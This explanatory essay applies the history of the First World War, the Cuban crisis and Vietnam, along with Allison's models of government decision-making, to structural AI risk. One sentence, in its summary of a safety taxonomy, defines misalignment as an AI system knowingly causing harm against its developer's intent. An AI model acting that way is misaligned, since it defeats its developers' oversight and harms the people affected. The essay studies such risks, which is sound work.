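# The First World War, the Cuban Missile Crisis and the Vietnam War as lessons for AI risk

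## How reasonable decisions can add up to a disaster

Historians and political scientists have long studied the First World War, the Cuban Missile Crisis and the Vietnam War to understand how governments full of capable people ended up in, or very near, disasters that few of those people wanted. Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) now draw on that work. They argue that AI could do great harm without a malicious user or a malfunctioning system, because companies and states under pressure may each take steps that make sense to them but together leave everyone worse off.

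In the summer of 1914 a gunman killed the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne in Sarajevo, and within six weeks most of Europe's great powers were at war. *The Brutal Realities of World War I (Abridged)*, from Facing History & Ourselves, gives 8,598,009 military dead out of about 65 million men under arms. Prost (2014) argues in *War Losses* that the usual military estimates are too low and that any figure for civilian deaths is much more conjectural.

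In October 1962 the United States discovered Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba, and for nearly two weeks the two governments were close to nuclear war. Soviet fire killed one American pilot, but the crisis ended without a war, so unlike the other two cases it was a near miss.

From the 1950s on, successive American presidents expanded a commitment to defend South Vietnam, first with money and advisers and later with more than half a million troops. The North still won in 1975. The National Archives' *Vietnam War U.S. Military Fatal Casualty Statistics* lists 58,220 American military deaths. WorldAtlas' *How Many Americans Were Killed In The Vietnam War?* reports Vietnam's official 1995 estimate that about two million civilians and 1.1 million communist fighters died.

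### Locally rational decisions

A locally rational decision is one that is reasonable given what the decision-maker knows, wants and can do at that moment, regardless of what it leads to when combined with other people's choices. The term comes from research on accidents at work. *Perspectives on Human Error*, a chapter on how skilled people in fields such as medicine and aviation make mistakes, bases it on the economist Herbert Simon's idea of bounded rationality. Nobody can gather all the evidence, or recall everything they know when they need it. Goals conflict, and time pressure often forces people to choose before the evidence is in. Their behaviour can therefore be rational "though possibly erroneous". Whether a decision is locally rational depends on the situation as the person saw it, not on the rules or the outcome. Canada's energy regulator, in its guidance on *Local Rationality*,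 tells companies investigating an accident to work out how each person's actions "likely made sense at that moment in time".

A series of locally rational decisions can end badly without malice or an accident. A malicious person wants the harm, and in an accident something fails to do what its makers or operators intended, as when a valve sticks or a program misreads a sensor.

Foolish decisions are harder to separate from reasonable ones, and the argument over Vietnam is partly about which kind American officials made. In *The March of Folly*, the historian Barbara Tuchman defined folly as the "pursuit of policy contrary to self-interest". According to White's *Behind War*, she also required that people at the time saw the policy was counterproductive and that a feasible alternative existed. The New York Review of Books, in its review of Tuchman's book, lists a further condition, that the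 policy be the work of a group and not of one ruler. Vietnam is among her main examples. If she is right about it, American officials continued despite advice they had already heard, and it is too generous to call their decisions reasonable at the time.

Her conditions are also useful because an investigator with enough freedom to guess at someone's beliefs and goals can make almost any act look reasonable, and then the idea of local rationality explains nothing. Calling a decision locally rational requires evidence of the information the person had at the time. If the person read a warning and set it aside, that counts against calling the decision locally rational, but not decisively, because officials hear many warnings and most of what they are warned about never happens.

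### Structural risk

The political scientists Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe brought this way of thinking into AI policy. In *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019), they objected to the already widespread habit of sorting the dangers of AI into misuse and accidents. Misuse means using AI unethically, for instance to fake a video for political ends. In an accident, a system behaves in a way nobody intended, as when a self-driving car misinterprets its surroundings and hits something.

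Zwetsloot and Dafoe object that both categories focus attention on only the last step of a causal chain, where a person misused the technology or a system went wrong. The remedies then focus on that step too, with governments writing ethical guidelines, restricting obviously dangerous technology and punishing culprits. But the chain is often much longer and offers other places to intervene. Zwetsloot and Dafoe give the example of the European railways of 1914, which worked as their designers intended but, on a prominent but disputed reading, helped to bring on the war.

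Zwetsloot and Dafoe propose asking two questions instead. One is how AI changes the structure of a situation, meaning the environment and incentives that shape people's decisions. Their fullest example is nuclear deterrence, which depends on each state's ability to retaliate after a first attack. AI that is very good at sifting sensor data might let one state find another's hidden submarines and mobile missiles. A government that feared losing those weapons would have a reason to escalate early in a crisis, even if it only wanted to defend itself. AI could therefore raise the risk of a war in which no AI systems were used. They leave open how plausible this scenario is. They see the same kind of effect in cyber operations, if AI helps attackers more than defenders, and in markets where AI favours the biggest firms.

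The other question is how the existing structure changes the way people build and use AI. Competition may contribute to a harm that looks like a plain accident. For example, Uber engineers had switched off a test car's emergency braking before its fatal crash in 2018. Legislatures and courts can change such incentives within a country if regulators have the money and competence, but no authority can do so between countries. Zwetsloot and Dafoe cite the former Pentagon official Bob Work, who knew that autonomous weapons carry a risk of accidents but still expected the United States to adopt them if its adversaries did and gained an advantage by "operating at machine speed".

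The approaches differ most clearly in which change people imagine making. Someone thinking about misuse imagines a malicious person with different motives or less access, while someone thinking about accidents imagines a more patient or competent engineer. Zwetsloot and Dafoe assume that in many situations, one such change would leave the level of risk about the same. They compare this to an avalanche, where learning what set off the snow may be less useful than learning how the slope got so steep. By this test, a risk is structural if it comes from the incentives and constraints a technology creates or encounters, and would remain if any one person behaved better.

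The test is more persuasive for a class of harms than for a single event. One engineer who refuses a shortcut can prevent a particular crash, and one foreign minister who holds back in July 1914 might prevent that particular war. The structural claim has to be that, under the same pressures, another engineer or another crisis would soon have produced much the same result. Nobody can rerun history to check this, so the claim needs historians. Zwetsloot and Dafoe likewise want historians and social scientists to join the engineers and ethicists who already work on AI policy. If one actor's restraint does little, actors have to change course together, as they propose. They cite the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and the Montreal Protocol as evidence that rival nations sometimes do so.

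### What later writers did with the category

Later work adopted the category of structural risk. *Risk management in the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022), a paper on the European Union's AI law, lists it alongside accident and misuse risks and cites Zwetsloot and Dafoe on it.

The most prominent adoption of this idea came from Google DeepMind. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out how the company means to prevent severe harm from artificial general intelligence (AGI), here roughly AI that matches the top one per cent of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks. The paper sorts the dangers into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risk. Misalignment covers a system that knowingly causes harm against its developer's intent, and mistakes cover a system that causes harm without knowing it. Structural risk is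 harm from the interplay of several people, organisations or AI systems that a change in one person's behaviour, one system's alignment or one system's safety controls would not have prevented. Dafoe is a co-author, and this is very nearly the test of 2019, extended to cover AI systems as well as people. Making one AI system perfectly obedient would therefore not remove a structural risk.

Shah and colleagues then leave structural risks out of the scope of their plan. They argue that each one tends to need its own approach, and often new norms or institutions, which a developer is badly placed to supply. This is a fair argument and also a good example of local rationality, because a company works on what it controls. The four areas overlap, and the researchers expect some of their technical work to help with structural risks too. But addressing those risks falls mainly to governments and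 to agreements among companies, and the researchers warn of a possible race to the bottom on safety without such an agreement.

Other writers have used "structural" more broadly. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, reviewed many existing classifications and found the choice of categories fairly subjective. One has headings for an AI race and for organisational risks, while others use the term "systemic risks". Chin applies "structural" to harms that arise along non-linear paths, and draws on Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents", in which small failures in a complex and tightly connected system interact in ways that nobody foresaw. That is a claim about how the parts of a system affect one another, while Zwetsloot and Dafoe's is about what people have reason to do, and either can be true without the other.

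*Beyond Accidents and Misuse* (Kilian, 2024) takes a still broader view of structural risks and divides them into three groups. In the first, the structure comes before the AI hazard, as when a developer under competitive pressure releases a model before testing it thoroughly. In the second, the AI system comes first and society changes in response; Kilian's example is the algorithms that choose what people see on social media. The third consists of feedback loops, in which social structures and AI hazards make each other worse. Kilian treats these as especially dangerous, though he admits that deciding which cause came first is a chicken-and-egg problem. He also reports that some researchers regard most AI risks as structural. They may be right that most have some structural cause, but a label that fits nearly every risk does not help anyone choose between remedies. The one-agent test is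 worth keeping because some harms would go away if one person or company behaved better, and the test does not count those as structural.

Writers on AI discuss competition more than any other structural pressure. In *AI Governance*, Dafoe describes a high-stakes race for advanced AI in which the parties cut corners on safety, and says the same of anything else of value, such as privacy, that a competitor can give up for an advantage. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that a firm that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less careful rival, while third parties bear much of the harm from an unsafe product. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) instead locates the trouble inside the organisation. It argues that a developer can complete every safety process it has and still drift toward failure, without anyone being negligent or malicious.

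None of this makes a bad result inevitable. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) claims only that behaviour that is rational for each competitor does not guarantee the safest result for all of them. Legal liability, coordination and the commercial value of a reliable product can all lead competitors to act more safely. One has to establish for each industry whether competition makes it less safe.

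### The security dilemma

Much of the theory behind these arguments comes from the study of war. In a security dilemma, the steps one side takes to be safer make the other less safe, so both arm. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, contrasts states with householders, who can put bars on their windows without alarming anyone except burglars. Before 1914 Britain needed a navy large enough to protect its shipping, but any navy of that size could also seize German colonies and cut off German trade, whatever ministers in London intended. The British in turn objected to Germany's new fleet as a weapon aimed at them. Jervis thinks they were half right, so the rivalry involved real hostility as well as fear.

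A footnote in the same article describes a 1903 British army memorandum on whether to build a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. The memorandum compared the results if only Britain built a line, if only Russia did and if both did, and it favoured building. It did not mention the possibility that neither would build.

A simple game shows how much can depend on that missing option. Two states each choose to wait or mobilise. Mobilising means calling up reservists and moving the army to its war positions, which in 1914 meant moving it mainly by rail. The numbers are invented, and a higher number means a result the state prefers. The first number in each pair is for state A and the second is for state B.

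| | B waits | B mobilises |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A mobilises** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each state's best outcome is peace, and its worst is to wait while the other mobilises. A's best choice therefore depends on the probability *p* it assigns to B mobilising. If A waits, it gets 4 if B waits and 0 if B mobilises, an average of 4 − 4*p*. If A mobilises, it gets 3 if B waits and 1 if B mobilises, an average of 3 − 2*p*. Waiting is better as long as *p* is below 1/2.

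Suppose faster trains make mobilising alone more rewarding, raising the 3 in the table to 3.8. This is a larger first-mover advantage, the gain from acting before a rival does. Both states still prefer peace, at 4, to any other result, and neither has become more aggressive. But mobilising is now worth 3.8 − 2.8*p*, so waiting is better only if *p* is below 1/6. A government that puts the chance of a rival mobilisation at one in five would have waited before, when waiting was worth 3.2 and mobilising 2.6. Waiting is still worth 3.2, but mobilising is now worth 3.24, so the government mobilises. If the other government reasons the same way, both get 1 instead of the 4 they could have had.

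The idea of such a threshold goes back to the nuclear strategists of the Cold War. In *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*, Daniel Ellsberg (1960), then an economist at the RAND Corporation, studied the American and Soviet choice between waiting and launching an all-out nuclear strike. He called the threshold the "critical risk". In the table, it equals *a* / (*a* + *b*), where *a* is what a state gives up if it mobilises against a rival who would have waited (4 − 3 = 1), and *b* is what it loses if it waits while the rival mobilises (1 − 0 = 1). If *a* falls to 0.2, the threshold drops from 1/2 to 1/6.

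Ellsberg worried that when the critical risk is low, an attack can look like a rational response to the kind of highly ambiguous alarm that any warning system occasionally produces. He applied this to a proposal to put fixed, unprotected American missiles in Europe as a deterrent. Because a surprise Soviet attack could destroy them on the ground, they would add little to American retaliation but a good deal to an American first strike. Soviet leaders would then have more to fear from waiting, which would lower their critical risk, so weapons meant to prevent an attack could make one more likely. Missiles on submarines have the opposite effect, because they are hard to destroy and much less useful for a first strike.

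The chance *p* also changes, because each side's estimate depends on what it thinks the other side expects. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, Schelling (1958) examined whether two rational players who fully understand their predicament can still be its victims, as each one's fear increases the other's. This might happen in the mobilisation game, because a state that knows its rival's threshold has fallen to 1/6 has more reason to expect the rival to mobilise, and so more reason to mobilise itself.

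The mobilisation game has the preferences of a stag hunt, although people often describe an arms race as a prisoner's dilemma. The stag hunt is named after Rousseau's story of hunters who will all eat well if they trap a stag together, but who may each run after a rabbit for fear that somebody else will. The game would become a prisoner's dilemma if the reward for mobilising alone rose above 4, say to 5. Mobilising would then yield 5 rather than 4 if the rival waited, and 1 rather than 0 if the rival mobilised. It would be the better choice whatever the rival did, and no amount of trust would change that in a single round. Jervis points out that players who expect to meet again indefinitely can still come to cooperate.

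The difference matters for the one-agent test because better behaviour by one party can be enough in the mobilisation game, but only if the other party can verify it in time. Suppose that both states have mobilised and one stands down. The other then does best to stand down too, since 4 beats 3, whereas in the prisoner's dilemma it would do best to exploit the move. It also helps to reduce the harm to a state that waits while its rival mobilises, and Jervis regards the fear of being exploited as the strongest force behind the security dilemma. If that state gets 0.5 instead of 0, with the other payoffs unchanged, waiting remains the better choice until the chance that the rival mobilises reaches 2/3. States in a one-off prisoner's dilemma need something stronger, such as an enforceable agreement.

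Both games treat each state as a single player with fixed preferences. But the governments of 1914 and 1962 were made up of ministries, general staffs and navies that wanted different things and followed their own routines. The political scientist Graham Allison made this central to his work on the Cuban crisis.

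## Allison's three explanations of what governments do

When a government does something puzzling, most people look for a goal that makes the act sensible, as if the country were one person making a reasoned choice. Allison (1968), in *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, found this habit among newspaper readers, officials and foreign policy specialists. He thought it useful for many purposes but incomplete. His paper, which RAND circulated, set out two other explanations based on what happens inside the government. In 1971 he expanded it into a book, *Essence of Decision*, which became a standard text on bureaucracy and foreign policy.

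Allison introduced the three explanations with a comparison to chess. Suppose an observer can see the moves of a game on a screen but not who is making them. At first, the observer would probably assume that a single player plans each move in order to win, as in the rational-actor model (Model I). After several games, the observer might notice the king's rook, the bishop and their pawns repeatedly attacking according to a fixed plan. This might suggest that a few loosely allied organisations each move their own pieces by routine, as in the organisational-process model (Model II). Or the black rook might make a move that loses black a knight and gains the side nothing, but makes the rook the main guardian of that part of the board. This would suggest that several players with different aims share control of the pieces and bargain over the moves, as in the bureaucratic-politics model (Model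 III).

### Model I: a nation with a goal

In Model I, the analyst treats what a government does as a choice made by the nation. The analyst assumes that the nation has one set of goals, sees one list of options, makes one estimate of what would follow from each, and picks the option that serves its goals best. If the nation acted in a certain way, it must have had a goal that the act served. The explanation is complete once the analyst has found such a goal and shown that the act was a reasonable way to pursue it. The political scientist Hans Morgenthau explained the First World War this way, by the great powers' fear of a change in the European balance of power.

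Good analysts check the supposed goal against the details. Arnold Horelick and Myron Rush, two RAND specialists on the Soviet Union, considered whether Moscow had put missiles in Cuba merely to test American intentions. They rejected the idea because the Soviets were installing not just medium-range missiles but also intermediate-range ones, which were more expensive and easier to see. Model I also yields predictions, since a government should be less likely to choose an option as its disadvantages grow. Nuclear deterrence and the mobilisation game both rest on that reasoning.

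Treating a government as a single actor is harder when no single goal explains its actions. In 1967 the American president and the *New York Times* were puzzled that the Soviet Union was building a defence against ballistic missiles while its relations with the United States were improving. Allison pointed out that this is a paradox only if you assume that one mind chose both policies.

### Model II: organisations and their routines

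Allison guessed that the missile defence came from the PVO, the Soviet air-defence organisation, which had the budget and the priorities to keep developing such systems. If so, perhaps nobody had weighed the project against better relations with Washington. Analysts using Model II explain an organisation's output by identifying the organisation and the routines that produced it.

A government has more problems than its leaders can handle, so it divides them among departments, such as those for diplomacy, defence and intelligence. Each department needs some power to act on its share, and that power gives it considerable freedom to decide what deserves attention.

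Each organisation then develops parochial priorities. Officers in the United States Air Force won promotion through years of service to its mission, worked mostly with one another and received steady information about enemy aircraft. Allison thought this made their continual search for new manned bombers predictable. Such organisations mainly try to avoid certain discomforts, such as a smaller share of the budget. Kennedy's first defence budget gave the Air Force about four per cent more money but a smaller share of the total, and the Air Force's angry response baffled many civilians in the Pentagon.

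An organisation needs standard operating procedures, which are fixed rules for handling a type of situation, to get hundreds of people to act together. The rules have to be simple enough for ordinary people to learn and apply without much thought. Allison accepted that, with the same staff, time and money, following such rules produces better results on average than treating every case afresh. But the rules can produce slow or unsuitable responses to an unusual case, and the cases that interest historians are often unusual.

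Organisations combine these procedures into rehearsed programmes, such as fighting an enemy unit or building a base, and each organisation has a limited repertoire. Allison compared this to American football, in which the quarterback calls a play that the team has already practised. Leaders in a crisis likewise choose among the things their organisations know how to do, and Allison gave the Russian tsar in July 1914 as an example. The repertoire also depends on which scenarios the organisation has chosen to prepare for. The Air Force's Tactical Air Command designed its planes and trained its pilots to fight enemy aircraft, although it was more likely to be needed to support ground troops in Vietnam.

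If no programme fits, the organisation has to search for a solution. It starts from the discomfort it wants to end, and looks first for solutions close to the symptom, then for ones close to what it already does. People with different training look in different places. Such a search is likely to end in a small change to existing policy, even if a larger change would work better.

Allison drew three bold claims from this. One is that leaders can "substantially disturb, but not substantially control" large organisations. They can intervene and set standards for judging performance, but the right standards are hard to specify, and an American president controls few of the rewards and punishments that matter to officials. Franklin Roosevelt complained that changing anything in the Navy was like punching a feather bed until you were exhausted and then finding it "just as it was before".

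Allison also claimed that the best prediction of what an organisation will do tomorrow is what it is doing today. Budgets, priorities and procedures change by small amounts, and dramatic change comes mainly after an undeniable failure, when outsiders demand it and new people replace some of the old ones. He claimed too that organisations keep programmes going long after the costs exceed the benefits, because they have acquired a stake in them. Even when an organisation is directly asked for something new, it can use the added resources for existing work. In March 1940 General George Marshall, the Army's chief of staff, asked its intelligence division to set up a branch to evaluate information. The division got more staff but put most of them into its existing espionage programme, and at the end of 1941 it was still concerned almost entirely with subversion.

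The Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor that December is Allison's main short example of Model II. He took the facts from Roberta Wohlstetter's study of the intelligence available to the Americans. Admiral Husband Kimmel, who commanded the Pacific Fleet, had received a war warning in late November. He also knew that Japan had changed its codes, that Tokyo had ordered its embassies to destroy code machines and secret papers, and that the local Japanese consul was burning documents. Anyone who assumed an honest and competent commander would have predicted, wrongly, that the fleet would be out of the harbour, that aircraft would be patrolling the island, that the emergency warning centre would be staffed and that the Army would know of the danger under the joint defence plan. Someone who holds on to Model I must then suppose either mass incompetence or a conspiracy. Allison's explanation is that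 the Navy was following its routine, and did almost the same things on 7 December as on the two days before.

The Japanese air attack on the Philippines also succeeded, despite nine hours' warning. General Douglas MacArthur had ordered the heavy bombers to a safer airfield days earlier, but the Army had not moved them and had instead kept reinforcing the island, which it knew how to do.

Pearl Harbor is weaker evidence against Model I than it first appears. A list of warnings compiled after the attack leaves out everything else that reached Admiral Kimmel's desk. Discussing the intelligence about Cuba, Allison said that facts that look like clear signals in hindsight are often indistinguishable from noise at the time. A sensible commander who did not know where Japan would strike might also have kept the routine. To choose between the explanations, a historian would have to find out whether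 Kimmel considered changing the routine and decided against it, or never considered it.

### Model III: officials who bargain

In Model III, government actions are the outcome of bargaining among the people at the top of these organisations, who do not form a single mind either. An explanation has to show who took part, what each person wanted, how much power each had and where they misunderstood one another.

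Allison calls these people players, and their posts strongly influence what they can and must do. An American Secretary of State advises the president, conducts serious negotiations, speaks for the administration in Congress and defends the interests of the State Department. These duties can conflict, as when a secretary gives way to the Secretary of Defense to stay close to the president and so strains the loyalty of the department's own officials. Allison made famous a slogan for the influence of an official's post, "where you stand depends on where you sit". In the dispute over the B-36 bomber, Admiral Arthur Radford testified that the plane was a "bad gamble with national security", while the Secretary of the Air Force praised its power to destroy distant targets that armies might need years to reach. Officials don't have to be selfish or cynical to disagree in this way. Allison assumes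 that the stakes are high and that reasonable people disagree, so conscientious officials feel obliged to fight for what they think is right.

How well each player does depends on their formal authority, expertise and outside support, on their skill and will in using these advantages, and on what the other players think of both. It also depends on the established channel for the type of issue. Decisions on buying weapons, for example, go through the annual budget, while a crisis goes to a small circle from the White House and the main departments. The channel determines who takes part, when, and whose staff will carry out the decision.

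Officials are also pressed for time, so they deal with the decision due today rather than the whole problem. Those who hesitate lose their chance to influence the decision, so someone who is only 51 per cent sure has reason to argue as if certain. Winning support often requires a proposal vague enough that people can accept it for different reasons, which leaves the decision unclear when it has to be carried out.

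All this can lead to a result that nobody chose. For example, three officials might be considering three measures: sending military advisers to an ally, bombing its enemy's supply lines and publicly promising to defend it. Each official thinks that two of the measures would be prudent and all three would be reckless, but each wants to leave out a different one. Each measure therefore has majority support, and all three could be adopted.

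| | Send advisers | Bomb supply lines | Promise defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Official A** | yes | yes | no |
| **Official B** | yes | no | yes |
| **Official C** | no | yes | yes |

If they vote on the measures one at a time, each passes two to one, and the government adopts the package that all three officials consider reckless. Real bargaining is less orderly than a vote. Allison describes government policy as a collage of formal decisions, speeches, the wording of cables, and mistakes. But the example shows why an analyst who infers a single intention from the whole package may find one that nobody had.

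Model III is also the hardest to apply, because documents seldom record the bargaining. The analyst needs to interview many participants before their memories fade, and each knows only a small part of what happened.

Allison used Japan's decision to attack Pearl Harbor to warn against too much confidence in nuclear deterrence, which assumes that no government will choose national suicide. Japan attacked even though Admiral Isoroku Yamamoto, who designed the attack, expected victories for six months to a year and had no confidence of winning a war that lasted two or three years. Allison thought Americans who had followed the series of decisions in Tokyo would have seen a considerable chance of war. Yamamoto's forecast does not by itself support Model III, because a single rational leader might also accept a bad gamble if the alternative looked worse. Similarly, a state in the mobilisation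 game may mobilise even though it would prefer peace.

An analyst's advice can depend on the choice of model. Allison ended his paper by asking when North Vietnam would surrender. According to Model I, it would do so once the harm from fighting outweighed the benefits, so more bombing should help. Allison doubted this because governments had held out beyond that point in all five earlier cases he examined. Under Model II, leaders learn about their losses from their own armed forces, whose reports are likely to understate them. Under Model III, people whose careers depend on a war rarely conclude that it has failed, so a government makes peace only after power shifts to colleagues who already doubted the war. Bombing might then hasten or delay surrender, depending on whom it strengthened in Hanoi. North Vietnam won the war, so nobody could test these forecasts of its surrender.

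### Presidential power and responsibility

Krasner (1972), in *Are Bureaucracies Important?*, called this approach misleading, dangerous and compelling. He thought it dangerous because voters can hold leaders responsible only if the leaders control what the government does. If routines and bargains constrain every president in the same way, there is no sense in voting for a different one. Krasner's main example was Vietnam, which Arthur Schlesinger, a historian who had worked for Kennedy, described as a war that no president had "desired or intended". Krasner instead blamed the Cold War ideology and hubris of Kennedy and Johnson, and he suspected that leaders found the bureaucratic explanation compelling because it excused their failures.

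This argument does not refute Allison, because an explanation can be convenient and still be true. But it shows that a structural explanation needs evidence that officials lacked room to resist pressure, not just that they were under it.

Krasner's argument that the approach is misleading bears more directly on whether it is true. The president chooses the heads of the departments, can dismiss them, decides whose advice to hear and influences their budgets. In Krasner's view, bureaucracies make policy on their own only where the president is not paying attention, and what a president pays attention to depends on his values. Krasner also found that officials often do not take the positions their jobs would suggest. In 1966 and 1967, for example, the Secretary of Defense argued for diplomacy over Vietnam, while the Secretary of State defended the prerogatives of the military. Krasner thought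 Model II could not explain sharp changes such as President Nixon's visit to China. He added that following routines is rational, because searching for alternatives and coordinating a large staff take effort.

The political scientist Robert Art made a related argument in 1973, which Bendor and Hammond discuss in *Rethinking Allison's Models* (1992). Art argued that senior officials often share an outlook before any bargaining begins. They were unanimous about using force in Korea and in the Dominican Republic once they saw that nothing less would achieve American aims. If officials are divided, the president gains freedom, because almost any choice will have a supporter among them.

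Presidents do sometimes have to bargain with their own appointees. Bendor and Hammond say this is probably because a subordinate may have allies in Congress who can hurt the president, or may know things the president does not. They think a subordinate can use such knowledge better by quietly manipulating the president than by bargaining openly, which would alert the president that something was wrong. They also cite a 1975 study by Wilfrid Kohl, who compared several models of presidential policymaking and found that bureaucratic politics flourished mainly when the president and his aides paid little attention or had no clear preference.

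Hoyt (2000), in *Bureaucratic Politics and the Foreign Policy Process*, turned such objections into three conditions for using Model III: a group makes the decision, no member can settle it alone, and the members disagree. By this standard the Cuban crisis was an odd choice of example, because in Hoyt's reading Kennedy himself chose the blockade. Vietnam may suit the model better in periods when presidents left decisions to others, but that has to be shown for each decision.

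### Problems in the logic

Bendor and Hammond mostly examined how the models work rather than the history. They concluded that Allison had made Model I too weak for a fair comparison with the other two. His rational actor seems to pursue one main goal, considers a single moment and faces no uncertainty. The model itself also leaves out how one government's best choice depends on another's.

They illustrate the last point with a game in which the Soviet Union decides whether to place missiles in Cuba and the United States decides how closely to inspect. If the Soviets place missiles, the United States gets a payoff of 1 from close inspection and −1 from casual inspection. If they do not, it gets −1 from close inspection, because the effort is wasted, and 2 from casual inspection. The Soviets want to place missiles only if inspection is casual. No pair of definite choices is stable, because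 one side always has a reason to change. Let *q* be the probability that the Soviets place missiles. Close inspection is worth 2*q* − 1 to the United States and casual inspection is worth 2 − 3*q*, so the United States is indifferent between them only when *q* is 3/5. In equilibrium, each side chooses at random, with probabilities that leave the other indifferent. Two perfectly rational governments can therefore surprise each other, so a surprise is not evidence that routines or bargaining caused it.

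Bendor and Hammond object to Model II on the grounds that simple rules need not produce simple behaviour. In their illustration, which is not meant to describe a real agency, each decision depends only on the one before it, according to the rule that the next value is 3.7*x*(1 − *x*). Starting from 0.4, the rule gives 0.888, 0.368, 0.861 and 0.444, and the series never settles down, so a fixed rule does not guarantee predictable results. Similarly, in chess, which Allison himself uses as a comparison, six kinds of piece with simple moves produce more possible games than anyone could ever play.

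A disaster-relief agency, to take a more ordinary case, may follow the same procedures every day, but what it does tomorrow depends on whether there is a flood. Today's behaviour is therefore a good guide to tomorrow's only if circumstances stay much the same, which is least likely in a crisis. Part of Model II still holds, because an unchanged routine can produce a startling act in a situation it wasn't designed for.

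Bendor and Hammond also think that Allison undervalued routines. Herbert Simon, whose work Allison drew on, saw them as a way for people with limited attention to achieve together what none could alone. In developing the Polaris missile, for instance, the Navy had several teams work separately on one key component. If each of four independent teams has an even chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1/2)⁴, or about 94 per cent. Allison compared organisations with a perfectly rational individual, which makes any real organisation look clumsy. It would be fairer to compare them with the same people working without procedures.

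Model III includes too much, which is the opposite of Model I's fault. Posts, personalities, friendships, past commitments, deadlines and misunderstandings all count, and Allison does not say how much each matters or how they combine. He also fails to distinguish officials who want different things from officials who want the same thing but disagree about how to get it. This matters because officials with a common goal may be able to settle a dispute with evidence instead of bargaining. The boundary between Model III and Model II is also unclear, since both involve several actors with conflicting aims and incomplete information.

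These weaknesses make the theory hard to test. Hoyt reports that Art, and later David Welch in a 1992 review of Models II and III, objected that so many things influence an official's opinion that there is no way to predict when the organisation's interests will prevail. Hoyt adds that rigorous attempts had failed to find a link between officials' posts and their policy positions. That is strong evidence against the slogan that where you stand depends on where you sit, but weaker evidence against the broader claim that divided governments produce policies nobody planned, because the divisions need not come from officials' posts.

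### The 1999 edition

Allison and the historian Philip Zelikow published a revised edition of *Essence of Decision* in 1999. Zelikow had helped to transcribe Kennedy's recordings of White House meetings at the time, and the new edition contained much more evidence about the crisis. Allison and Zelikow also updated the discussion of other research, including work on game theory, and renamed Model II the organisational behaviour model. Hoyt found only slight changes to the ideas in Model III. Allison and Zelikow maintained that officials are "strongly influenced" by their posts, but rejected the view that a post determines an official's opinion.

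That is more plausible than the slogan, but it leaves open how strong the influence is and when other loyalties will outweigh it. Hoyt also wanted a better account of how a divided group reaches a decision, since bargaining is only one way. The historian Barton Bernstein (2000) was harsher. In *Understanding Decisionmaking, U.S. Foreign Policy, and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, he judged that the new edition did not explain the crisis and left some of the original's conceptual problems unresolved.

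The models remain useful as sources of questions, and Allison never thought that a historian had to pick just one. He suggested that Model I could show why some strong American response to the missiles was likely, while Models II and III could help explain its timing and form. With Model I, an analyst of any case asks what the government wanted, which options it saw and what it expected from each. With Model II, the analyst asks which organisations produced each part of the event, and what they were already doing or had prepared to do. With Model III, the analyst asks who had a say, what each of them was trying to get, and whether any of them wanted the result.

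## July 1914: mobilisation plans and the outbreak of the First World War

Allison used July 1914 as one of his illustrations of Model II, and Zwetsloot and Dafoe used that month's railways as their example of a harmful technology that worked as designed. Both rely on a view of the war's origins that many historians reject. 1914-1918-online's *The Historiography of the Origins of the First World War* describes more than a century of debate over whether to explain the war by the long-term character of international politics or by choices made in the last weeks of peace, and no consensus has lasted long. The order of events matters because railway timetables cannot have forced a decision that a government took before any army had begun to mobilise.

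### From Sarajevo to the ultimatum

On 28 June 1914 Gavrilo Princip, a young Bosnian Serb, shot dead Archduke Franz Ferdinand, the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne. The Austrian authorities soon learned that Princip and his companions had got their weapons in Serbia with help from Serbian officers. They did not know whether the Serbian government was behind the plot, and an official they sent to Sarajevo to investigate reported in mid-July that he had no proof that it was.

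Vienna's larger fear was that Serbia would break up the empire. Serbia had almost doubled its territory in the Balkan Wars of 1912 and 1913, and many Serbs wanted to unite with the Slavs living under Austrian rule. In *New Light on 1914?* (Jervis, Trachtenberg and colleagues, 2017), a debate about who was responsible for the war, the historian Marc Trachtenberg cites a French diplomat's report that the Serbian finance minister had said in 1913 that a war against Austria would be "a blessed hour for us". Austrian ministers also expected their position to weaken over time. In early July the war minister, General Krobatin, argued for fighting immediately because the balance of power was bound to shift against Austria.

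On 5 and 6 July, Kaiser Wilhelm II and his chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, promised to support Austria whatever it decided to do about Serbia. According to a diary record of the discussion on 5 July, the German leaders generally believed that Russia would stay out if Austria moved quickly. They also feared Russia's future strength. Van Evera (1984), in *The Cult of the Offensive*, notes that the Russian government planned to enlarge its peacetime army by 40 per cent over four years, and that Bethmann thought Germany's position would be untenable once Russia had finished its military railways in Poland. Bethmann also remarked that Germany had a chance of winning if the war came from the east and Germany had to fight for Austria, rather than Austria for Germany.

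The promise therefore had some advantage for Germany whether or not Russia fought. If Russia stayed out, Austria, Germany's only dependable ally, would come out stronger. If Russia fought, it would do so before its army had grown, and Austria would certainly be on Germany's side. But the promise risked a European war, which Bethmann himself expected to overthrow "all that exists".

Austria took more than two weeks to act. The Hungarian prime minister objected at first, many soldiers were away for the harvest, and the foreign minister, Count Berchtold, wanted to wait until the French president had ended a visit to Russia. Austria sent Serbia an ultimatum on 23 July and gave it 48 hours to reply. Austrian ministers had written the ultimatum so that Serbia would refuse. Serbia accepted most of the terms but rejected the demand that Austrian officials take part in the investigation on Serbian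 soil.

In the crisis, Germany planned to present the Entente, the loose alliance of Russia, France and Britain, with an accomplished fact and then to be friendly. Surprise made some sense if the aim was to keep the war small. But Van Evera points out that it also gave the Entente no chance to warn Germany that it would respond, and diplomats no chance to find terms that Russia could accept.

On 28 July the Kaiser read the Serbian reply and thought it removed every reason for war. He suggested that Austria occupy Belgrade as a guarantee and go no further. Bethmann passed this on to Vienna that night, but told his ambassador to avoid giving any impression that Germany wanted to hold Austria back. By then Austria had declared war on Serbia, partly to prevent mediation.

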